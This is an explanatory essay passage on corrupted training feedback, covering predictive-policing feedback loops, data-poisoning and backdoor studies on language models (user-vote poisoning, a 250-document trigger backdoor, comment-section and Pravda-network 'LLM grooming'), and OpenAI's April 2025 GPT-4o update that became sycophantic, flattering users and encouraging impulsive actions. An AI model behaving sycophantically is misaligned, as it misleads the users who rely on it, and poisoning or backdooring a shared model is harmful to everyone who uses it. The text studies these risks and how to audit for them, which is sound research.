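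The studies do not show how easily someone could gain access to the record, or how many entries they could change before anyone noticed. They also do not show the worst an attacker could do, because a model mainly affects the patients it flags. Hospitals record outcomes for most patients, unlike police, who record only the incidents they learn about.

Checking records against other documents can reveal tampering, but it can't reveal whether an alert changed the outcome. If someone changes "died" to "survived", a death certificate can expose the false entry. If an alert saves a patient, every document will correctly show that the patient survived. To interpret that label, the hospital needs to know whether the alert changed the patient's care.

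## Crime forecasts trained on police records

Police records include only crimes that somebody reported or that officers came across themselves. Forecasts from software trained on these records therefore reflect both crime and where officers spent their time. If the police then send patrols where the software predicts crime, its forecasts affect which crimes enter the record next.

Police records have a problem that researchers call selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which cases have an observed outcome. A lender has the same problem with applicants it refuses, but it knows whom it refused. In police data, an unpatrolled street can look the same as a street without crime.

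### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled the problem using an urn of coloured balls in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In the model, one officer covers two districts, North and South. The urn starts with one ball for each past incident, coloured by district.

1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the district of that colour, and put the ball back.
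2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 50%, but the record starts with six incidents in North and four in South. The table shows one possible run.

| Day | Officer goes to | Finds a crime? | Recorded in North and South | Chance of North the next day |
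|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 6 and 4 | 60% |
| 1 | North | Yes | 7 and 4 | 64% |
| 2 | North | No | 7 and 4 | 64% |
| 3 | South | Yes | 7 and 5 | 58% |
| 4 | North | Yes | 8 and 5 | 62% |

The districts are equally dangerous, so each should get half of the patrols, but nothing in the process moves the share towards 50%. North's share stays at 60% when averaged over all possible runs. Each run settles at a level that depends on early chance events, and about two runs in three settle between 45% and 75%.

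A false record also has a lasting effect on the urn, because each record affects where the officer looks next. Two invented incidents in North at the start would raise its average long-run share from 60% to 67%. In the running averages described earlier, by contrast, the effect of a bad label eventually fades.

If the crime rates differ at all, the district with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues prove this for rates of 10% and 11%, where the second district has only 52% of the crime. But if each district starts with 100 records, the second district's share would reach only about 61% after 26,000 records, and reaching 90% would take trillions.

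A model that learns only from the last period's records gets there much sooner. The ratio between the districts grows by a factor of 1.1 each period, so an even split becomes 90% to 10% after 23 periods, or about two years with monthly retraining.

Real systems also learn from crimes that residents report, which enter the record no matter where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for this mixed case, assuming that both patrols and reports reflect the true crime rates. The table shows the share of patrols that goes to the region with the most recorded incidents, calculated with this formula from their estimates of daily drug use in three regions of Oakland, California.

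| Compared with | Correct share | Discovered incidents only | Discovered and reported, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-busiest region | 57% | 100% | 60% |
| A randomly chosen region | 61% | 100% | 66% |

Accurate reports reduce the error to a few percentage points. However, when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a widely sold forecasting program, it seemed vulnerable to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

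### Correcting for where patrols went

Suppose an officer spends 900 days in one district and 100 in another, and both have a crime rate of 10% a day. The record will show about 90 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. Ensign and colleagues' correction keeps each discovered incident with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. It therefore keeps 10% of the 90 incidents in the first district and 90% of the 10 in the second, leaving about nine in each.

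This throws away 82 of the 100 records. A related method from survey statistics keeps them all but divides each count by the district's share of patrols, so 90/0.9 and 10/0.1 both give 100. In simulations, the urn approached the correct shares with the first method. PredPol's forecasts also fluctuated around the correct values, though they remained noisy. The researchers changed only the data PredPol received, so a police department could do the same without access to the program's code.

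The department would need to know how likely it was to patrol each district and which incidents officers discovered themselves. It would also have to patrol every district sometimes, because weighting cannot recover crimes from districts that officers never patrol.

The correction also assumes that officers on patrol find crime at its true rate. If officers in one district search twice as many people per shift and find twice as many drugs, the corrected data will still show twice as much drug crime there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail when discovery and reporting rates do not follow true crime rates.

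### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on real records. The algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes, each of which makes others nearby more likely for a while:

predicted rate = background rate + sum over past incidents of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the incident)

Here θ is the expected number of further incidents that each incident triggers, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. With invented values of θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1, an incident yesterday adds about 0.027 to the number of incidents expected today. The formula has no term for patrols, so an incident that an officer went looking for counts the same as any other.

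Lum and Isaac compared Oakland's police records of drug crime with an independent estimate of drug use. To make the estimate, they applied drug-use rates from a national health survey to a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across Oakland, but recorded drug crimes were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These two areas, where most residents are non-white and low-income, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas of the city.

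The researchers then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 to see where it would have sent police. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal.

A second simulation added 20% to the number of crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. These additions raised the predicted crime rate in targeted areas further above the rate elsewhere. The feedback is milder than the urn model's because areas without targeted patrols kept their historical records.

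PredPol did not make these forecasts for Oakland's police, as The Markup (2021) points out, so the study shows what the algorithm would do with such data, not what happened in the city. The estimate of true drug crime also assumes that people use drugs where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use happens indoors. It adds that the second simulation doesn't depend on this estimate, since extra discoveries would distort even a representative record.

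### Calibrated to the record

Suppose two districts each have a 20% chance of a drug crime on any given day, and police record a crime only if a patrol is there.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of a crime | 20% | 20% |
| Days with a patrol | 90% | 10% |
| Days with a recorded crime | 18% | 2% |

A model trained on the record predicts 18% for district A and 2% for district B. These forecasts match the recorded frequencies exactly, so the measured ECE is zero, but the true ECE is 0.10. This is a case of the flip-rate formula in which no crimes are falsely recorded and the record misses 10% of crimes in A and 90% in B. As in the Paris thermometer case, the model forecasts the official record rather than the crimes themselves.

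If the department responds by patrolling A on 99% of days and B on 1%, the retrained model predicts 19.8% and 0.2%. These forecasts still match the record perfectly. The true ECE stays at 0.10 because the forecast for A improves as much as the one for B gets worse. But the predicted risk for A is now 99 times that for B, up from nine times.

The error in this example comes from counting unpatrolled days as crime-free when their outcomes are unknown. Patrol logs would reveal it, because officers recorded a crime on 20% of patrolled days in both districts.

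Neither Ensign and colleagues nor Lum and Isaac measured calibration. The true calibration of the police systems described below is unknown, and measuring it would take evidence from outside police records, such as a local survey of victims.

### Falsified and unlawfully produced records

The records discussed so far were all of real crimes. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) examined what happens when police also falsify records or produce them through unlawful stops and arrests. They studied 13 US jurisdictions where official investigations or court cases overlapped with the development or use of forecasting systems. In nine, data from the period of misconduct was available to the system. In the other four, the link between that data and the system was unclear.

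The table separates three claims that are easily confused: that misconduct occurred, that a forecasting system existed, and that the system used the affected records. HunchLab and RTMDx, like PredPol, are programs that forecast where crime will occur. Richardson and colleagues also discuss Los Angeles, which was not one of the 13 jurisdictions.

| Place | Misconduct or distortion | Forecasting system | Did it use the affected records? |
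|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Unconstitutional force, poor data collection, some false police reports, 2011–2016 | RTMDx; a list of high-risk people, from 2012 | Strong evidence that it did: both used arrest and other police data |
| New Orleans | Unlawful stops and arrests, some fabricated evidence, 2005–2011 | Palantir, 2012–2018 | Very likely: it used the department's data |
| New York | Biased stops, 2003–2012; an audit confirmed that police downgraded crimes | HunchLab pilot, 2015 | Likely: it used historical crime data |
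| Boston | Discriminatory stops, 2007–2010 | Retrospective study of a patrol programme, 2009 | Its data covered 2000–2009 |
| Philadelphia | Biased stops, 2005–2010 and 2017 | Pilot, 2010; HunchLab, from 2013 | The pilot used police data |
| Seattle | Excessive force, 2009–2011 | PredPol, from 2013 | It used crime data from 2008 onwards |
| Miami | Excessive use of firearms, 2008–2011 | IBM, 2011; HunchLab, 2014–2017 | IBM's system used historical crime data |
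| Newark | Unlawful stops, theft by officers, 2007–2012 | RTMDx pilot, 2012; PredPol | Possibly |
| Suffolk County, New York | Biased policing of Latinos, 2004–2011 | Unnamed system, reportedly since 2012 | Unknown |
| Baltimore | Unconstitutional stops, 2010–2016; planted evidence | County pilots; city system planned | Unclear |
| Ferguson | Unlawful stops, 2007–2016 | HunchLab in the surrounding county, from 2015 | Unclear |
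| Maricopa County | Biased stops, incomplete records, 2007–2011 and 2014–2017 | PredPol in Mesa; other systems in three cities | Unclear |
| Milwaukee | Biased stops, since 2008 | Funding for data-driven policing | Unclear |
| Los Angeles | 14,000 serious assaults recorded as minor, 2005–2012 | PredPol | No evidence either way |

Police misconduct does not always distort crime data. The findings for Seattle and Miami mainly concern excessive force, which is little evidence of whether the crime figures were wrong. In Los Angeles, however, the records were wrong. According to Richardson and colleagues, misclassified assaults hid a 7% rise in violent crime, and nobody discovered the error until 2015, after the police had begun working with PredPol.

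New York provides the clearest example of deliberate falsification. More than a hundred retired senior officers told researchers that pressure to show falling crime led some commanders to manipulate the figures. Some commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints, which kept real crimes out of the record. Other officers added false crimes to it by planting drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. These practices were not data poisoning in the strict sense, because the aim was to improve the statistics and nobody was trying to change a model's behaviour.

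Chicago's list shows how a forecast can generate new records about people. It scored their risk of being involved in a shooting, based mostly on arrest records rather than convictions. A 2017 release covered 398,684 people. More than a third of them had never been arrested or been the victim of a crime, yet almost 70% of that group had high risk scores.

A RAND Corporation study found that people on an early version of the list were 50% more likely than similar people to have at least one police contact card in the following year. Officers fill out these cards after street stops. The list did not reduce gun violence, and its only direct effect was on arrests. Because arrests fed into the scores, being on the list could help keep someone on it.

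Removing known bad records would not fully repair such data. Police departments have little incentive to identify bad records, and a software vendor cannot restore records of crimes that nobody recorded in the first place. Richardson and colleagues found that none of the legal agreements they reviewed restricted later use of data from the period of misconduct.

### Victims' reports and field trials

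PredPol said in its defence that it avoided the most vulnerable data. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company told reporters that it left out drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. It also excluded traffic citations and said it relied mainly on victims' reports. Car owners usually notice a theft whether or not a patrol was nearby, so the urn's feedback should be much weaker for car theft than for drug possession.

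Victims' reports also miss many crimes. Richardson and colleagues cite a US Justice Department estimate that victims report less than half of violent crimes. If two districts each have 100 burglaries, and residents report 60 in one and 30 in the other, a forecast based on reports will predict twice as many burglaries in the first. Extra patrols won't necessarily increase this error, but they won't correct it either. Policing can also affect whether people report crimes. In Maricopa County, federal investigators found that the sheriff's practices had made victims and witnesses less willing to come forward.

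Field trials give the companies some support. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared algorithmic forecasts with those of human crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department research-review website, reports that in Los Angeles, patrols based on the algorithm's forecasts reduced burglary and vehicle crime by an average of 7.4% per 1,000 minutes of patrol time, compared with patrols based on the analysts' forecasts. If the patrols had mainly uncovered hidden crimes, recorded crime should have risen. For these offences, deterrence may even reverse the feedback, as successful treatment does in hospital records.

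*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, a later analysis by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, found no significant difference between the two methods in the proportion of arrests by racial or ethnic group. This is evidence against the claim that the software made arrests more biased than existing practice. But human analysts often start from the same police records, so both methods could share an error. The Markup notes that PredPol's founders carried out this research.

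The trials and the Oakland simulation also concern different crimes. Together, they suggest that feedback is a serious risk where officers discover most offences and a smaller one where victims report them.

### Forecasting in 2026

The R Street Institute's review *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026) describes the results of predictive policing as mixed and says its promise depends on confirming that the tools work. New Orleans cancelled its contract with Palantir in 2018 after a public backlash, but other police forces are still adopting crime forecasts.

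In February 2026, researchers at the University of South Florida began a pilot with police in Sarasota to forecast crime and help place patrols in real time, according to *Камери, алгоритми й поліція* (2026), an article from the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал. The article also describes a wider shift from forecasting to investigative uses such as searching video. In June, the UK government launched PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million over three years to develop and test AI for police in England and Wales.

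Dubai's police use software to identify places where offences recur and to plan extra patrols. Gulf News' *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (2026) reports that the software draws on emergency reports and about five years of operational data. Emergency reports depend less on patrols than incidents that officers discover do, but the balance between the two in Dubai's data is unclear.

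A September 2026 article on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, based on an investigation by 404 Media, describes US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data to choose drivers for local police to stop. The police do not suspect these drivers of a specific crime. Records of what the searches find will cover only the drivers whom police stopped, so nobody can tell from them how often searches of other drivers would have found the same things.

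## Chatbots trained on users' votes, posts and web pages

A chatbot's feedback covers only the answers that users choose to rate, just as a police record covers only the incidents that officers learn about. The chatbot's labels are also less closely tied to the truth, because a thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, whether or not it was right.

Chatbots run on large language models, which write text by assigning a probability to each possible next token. Outsiders can change those probabilities in three ways, which differ in how soon they work and how long the effect lasts.

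| Route | When the model changes | What removes a bad change |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on answers | At the next update | Going back to an earlier version |
| Messages or posts | Within hours if the model learns continually, otherwise at the next update | Going back to an earlier version |
| Web pages | When the developer trains a new model on a fresh copy of the web | Sometimes only training another new model, though later training can weaken the effect |

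OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in the first year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, and a false page can make that one answer wrong without changing the model.

### How votes become probabilities

Developers use votes in preference training. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps.

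1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. If a share p of people prefer answer B to answer A, B's score is higher by ln(p/(1 − p)).
3. The developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier probabilities. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty.

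Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out where this process ends if training reaches its optimum:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × (share of people who prefer it)^(1/β)

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the scoring model, has the same optimum. Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the formula raises the vote shares to the 10th power or higher. The table uses β = 0.1 and compares the result with a model that matches the votes, as the lender's model matched its labels.

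| Votes for B | Model that matches the votes | Preference training, B starts at 50% | Preference training, B starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 45% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 86% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | 99.999% |

Suppose 1,000 honest votes split evenly and an attacker adds 100 votes for B. B's vote share rises only to 54.5%, but its probability rises from 50% to 86%.

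Random mistakes have much less effect. If everyone prefers A but a fifth of the votes are wrong by accident, A still ends up with a probability of 99.9999%. In the decision model Laya, by contrast, random label errors at that rate lowered average confidence by more than 20 points. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that amplifying the majority can therefore be useful. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference dataset they used, and much of that disagreement may have been noise.

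Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and votes on one question also affect the scores of answers to others. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its exact size.

### What one user's votes can do

Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLM Hypnosis* whether a single user could plant false information in a model that other people use. The simulated attacker could type messages and vote on the answers, like any user, but could not write the answers or edit the training data. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, using KTO, a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer instead of a comparison between two.

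In the first test, the attacker tried to plant facts about invented things, including an animal called a wag. The model trained on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which came from the attacker. The researchers then asked the model multiple-choice questions, each with one planted answer and one ordinary one, and counted how often it gave the planted answer the higher probability.

| Attacker's access | Planted answer preferred |
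|---|---|
| No attack | 5% |
| Messages and votes, two versions of the attack | 51% and 65% |
| Can also write the answers | 97% |

(The paper gives the first figure as 5% in one place and 0.05% in another.) Even the strongest attack only lowered the model's score on a short test of general knowledge from 63.2% to 62.9%, so an operator who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

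A larger test used four false financial headlines, including one about a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index in a single day. The figures are averages over 240 training runs per setting.

| Ordinary ratings | False headline preferred, no attack | With 1,000 ratings from the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% |

The attacker supplied 33% of the ratings in the first row and 9% in the second, so diluting the attack helped only a little. As few as 250 of the attacker's ratings could bring the figure to about 75%. In a third test, the model came to prefer code with a particular security flaw 53% of the time, up from 0–3%. That took 2,000 bad ratings out of 5,000, many more than the "few hundred" that Hilel and colleagues mention in their discussion.

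The votes changed weights that all users share, so the effect also reached people who asked ordinary questions about the subject. The 2026 workshop version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effect persists under DPO as well as KTO. But every test question offered just two answers, so guessing would pick the planted answer half the time. These tests don't show that a chatbot would bring up the false claim unprompted.

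Commercial training also differs from the experiment. The ordinary ratings came from a dataset that Zephyr had already trained on, and none concerned the attacker's subjects, so no honest user voted against the false claims. A large service could have far more than 10,000 ratings, and it may filter them before training. Hilel and colleagues point out that most providers don't disclose enough for outsiders to know. The researchers told major providers about the vulnerability. I expect obscure subjects to be the most exposed on a commercial service, since few honest votes would concern them.

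The study did not measure calibration, but we can derive a minimum error for the false headlines from the model's accuracy. With 2,000 ordinary ratings and 1,000 bad ones, the model was right on only 15% of the questions. If the two answers' probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%, the model's confidence in the answer it chooses is always at least 50%, so its ECE on these questions was at least 0.35.

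### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' votes can harm a model even when nobody is attacking it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

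OpenAI says the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an extra reward signal in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says votes sometimes favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

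This invented example shows how adding a signal can change which answer a model favors. An honest answer scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.3 on votes, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.8. Both start with a probability of 50%, and β is 0.1.

| Weight of votes in the reward | Honest answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward | Final probability of honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 88% |
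| 20% | 0.54 | 0.48 | 65% |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.56 | 31% |

At a weight of 20%, the honest answer is still more likely, so a developer might reasonably conclude that the votes are harmless. But another change that weakens the primary signal could then push the model past the tipping point of about 29%.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, but OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem. The lender's dashboard had the same flaw, with credit records in place of user approval. Only some expert testers raised a concern, saying the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. The company has since promised to test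 for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

OpenAI did not say how much of the change came from the votes, and it published no figures on the model's confidence, so the update's effect on calibration is unknown.

### Preference training and calibration

There is good evidence that preference training harms calibration even when nobody has corrupted the feedback. Slocum and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization (DPO) and found that its calibration on two sets of multiple-choice questions was significantly worse after training.

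They then added a setting, α, that rewards the model for keeping its answers varied:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(β/α) × (share who prefer it)^(1/α)

When α equals β, this is ordinary preference training. When α is 1 and both answers start out equally likely, the model matches the votes, so the attacker's 100 extra votes would raise B's probability to 54.5% instead of 86%. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, values of α between β and 1 gave better calibration than the model had before preference training, with accuracy similar to DPO's, but raising α too far reduced quality. A model that matches the votes is calibrated only to the votes, which can be wrong about the facts.

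Noisy or biased votes can't be the whole explanation for poor calibration. *Know When You're Wrong*, a March 2026 paper, compares training methods on a small model, Qwen3-4B, using identical data. It reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. For the classification tasks, the DPO data always paired the training label with a randomly chosen wrong one. The training label was preferred in every comparison, so p was 1 and the formula's optimum was a probability of 100%, however hard the question.

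Training on automatically marked answers has a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) examined reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on a verifiable result, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. The base models were already badly overconfident, with ECEs above 0.3, and the training increased their overconfidence.

The way the reward is calculated helps explain why. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right, another has a 30% chance, and the model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives the answers in those proportions, it earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average. If it always gives the first answer, it earns 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of giving the first answer towards 100%, while the squared error used in the lender example is lowest at 70%.

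*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work on another possible cause, "preference collapse", in which optimising for human preferences leads a model to ignore alternative answers that may be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the conversational format, because models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. It also points to benchmarks that reward guessing by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

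RLHF can also shift a model's confidence toward the user's beliefs. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time whether or not the user agrees with it, but its stated confidence is 95% when the user agrees and 65% when the user objects. If half of the users agree, its average confidence is 80%, which matches its accuracy, but its ECE is 0.15.

These studies examined ordinary training, without malicious votes. If the formula still roughly holds when votes are malicious, an attacker who wins the vote on a question would make the model highly confident in the wrong answer.

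### Tay and the messages it received

In a famous early case, users manipulated Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting racist and otherwise offensive messages soon after its launch. Microsoft had released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack in the first 24 hours by people who had exploited a vulnerability.

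How Tay learned is less clear than the story usually suggests. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a claim on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". According to PCWorld, many people believed that Tay both repeated phrases on request and added them to its vocabulary, but Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked. Repeating a phrase requires no learning, so the offensive posts alone don't prove that users' messages changed the model. No measurement of Tay's confidence is available, so its calibration is unknown.

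### A backdoor from 250 documents

Web pages reach a model more slowly, but an attacker needs no access to the chatbot to poison them. Most of a language model's training, called pretraining, uses collections of public text too large for anyone to read in full.

In 2025, a team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how many bad documents it takes to plant a backdoor (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came just before random gibberish. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

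The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would persist through the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

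The experiment trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It did not plant information, although an article about Russian propaganda on the Czech site Centrum.cz, *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, says 250 documents are enough to do so. The trigger phrase also appeared rarely or never in other text, which probably made the task easier. If a phrase appears only in the attacker's documents, gibberish follows it 100% of the time, however much other text there is. A false claim about a well-known subject, by contrast, appears alongside many true ones. If there are 10,000 accurate pages on a subject, 250 false pages make up 2.4% of the total, compared with 83% if the subject is obscure and has only 50 accurate pages.

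Souly and colleagues measured how unpredictable the models' text was, but not whether stated probabilities matched the facts. The effect on calibration is unknown.

### From trigger phrases to opinions and facts

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied comments under web articles, a more realistic source of bad text. They estimated how many comments would get through the collection and filtering of a typical training set.

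| Stage | Pages left out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Pages the attacker tries | 10,000 |
| Page has a comment section | 340 |
| Comment survives conversion to plain text | 244 |
| Page passes the quality filters | 13 |

That is about 0.13%, or twice Wikipedia's share of the same training set. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them, and used one public set of filters. Some sites would have blocked automated comments, so the true share could be lower.

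The team then tested whether such text could change a model's preference between two competitors, such as the carmakers Citroën and Renault. They pretrained models with up to 1.3 billion weights and checked how often each gave a higher probability to statements favouring the attacker's choice. These are the results for the largest model, before and after supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations.

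| Share of poisoned text | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of it at the highest dose, while the two largest kept less than 15%. At the lowest dose, the largest model was trained on about 520,000 tokens of poisoned text, more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Those documents installed a reliable backdoor, but the poisoned text here moved a preference by 11 points, and by only about two after fine-tuning.

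Calibration does not apply to opinions about car brands, which have no correct answer. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) tested facts by continuing the pretraining of existing models on plausible falsehoods. At poisoning ratios of 50% to 100%, more than 55% of the models' answers changed from true to false, often abruptly, while overall performance did not collapse. This is a concern for developers who keep updating a model on new text, although the share of poisoned text was far larger than 250 documents in a full training set. The researchers tracked the models' preferences between true and false statements, which is close to measuring confidence, but they report no calibration figures, so the effect on calibration is unknown.

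### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to target chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The practice has become known as "LLM grooming", a term that covers both pages a chatbot finds while answering and pages its model was trained on.

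Most of the evidence concerns what chatbots say or cite, much of which can come from live web searches. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. It had asked them about 15 false stories that the network had spread, according to The Decoder. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network was "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots, meaning the pages they look up.

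Later tests found much lower rates. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes a Harvard study that gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. According to Centrum.cz, chatbots tested by journalists at the German broadcaster NDR cited the network as a source for two of 30 questions.

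The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. When a false story is so obscure that few reliable outlets have covered it, a search may find little except the network's own pages. This is more likely to happen with questions about stories that the network itself spread. NewsGuard's figure is a useful warning about those questions but a poor estimate of how often ordinary users get propaganda.

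The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give 500,000 or more Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month in the European Union. The group multiplied rough figures for how many people use chatbots for news, what share of that news concerns Ukraine, how many answers each visit produces and what share of those answers is Russian-influenced. If each of the four figures were double the true value, the estimate would be 16 times the true number.

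There is less evidence about training, and it is newer. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by a research lab at the Atlantic Council, found the network's pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use as training data. It also reports signs that models had absorbed some of the content. Developers filter the archive before training, so a page in it does not necessarily reach a model. Repeating a question with web search switched off can help show whether a false claim came from training or from search. If the claim disappears, it probably came from a page the chatbot had just read, and removing that page from search results would fix the problem. If the claim remains, the model may have learned it in training, but possibly from a source outside the network.

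None of these tests measured how confident the chatbots were, so the network's effect on their calibration is unknown. Readers can also doubt a false story more easily when a chatbot names a dubious source for it than when it states the story as fact, but a simple count of repeated claims doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Some developers already exclude the Pravda network from their training data. TildeOpen's developers removed websites under EU sanctions, including the network's, and filtered other Russian-language text by topic. Blocking a list of sites is easy, but the same claims also circulate elsewhere. NDR found that 80% of the sources for the network's German edition were Telegram channels, so developers also need provenance checks that can trace a claim through its copies.

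## Detecting a corrupted feed and repairing the model

A dashboard that scores a model on the feed's labels shows only how well the model matches the feed. The lender's dashboard showed an ECE of zero while events the model gave an 82% probability happened 90% of the time. To find the error, the operator needs audit labels that are verified independently of the feed. The lender could, for example, ask a sample of borrowers for bank statements.

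### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the operator verifies n cases from a group with stated probability s, and the event really happens at rate r. The operator wants a false alarm in only 5% of audits when the model is right, and an 80% chance of noticing when it is wrong (the audit's power). The standard approximation is:

n = (1.96 × √(s(1 − s)) + 0.84 × √(r(1 − r)))² / (r − s)²

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms and the 0.84 sets the power. For s = 0.82 and r = 0.90, n is 158. The model predicts about 130 events in 158 cases, and the operator raises an alarm if the audit finds more than 139 or fewer than 120. At the real rate of 0.90, the audit would find about 142 events on average.

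| Stated probability | Real frequency | Verified cases needed (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 90% | 158 |
| 86% | 90% | 540 |
| 88% | 90% | 2,000 |
| 14% | 20% | 290 |
| 1.4% | 2% | 3,400 |
| 0.14% | 0.2% | 34,000 |

Halving the gap multiplies the number of cases to check by three or four. In each of the last three rows, the feed misses three in ten events and the audit needs to find roughly 60 to 70 real events. Finding that many requires checking more cases when events are rarer.

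These figures are for one group. An operator who audits ten groups this way has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong. Lowering that chance to about 5% takes 277 cases per group instead of 158.

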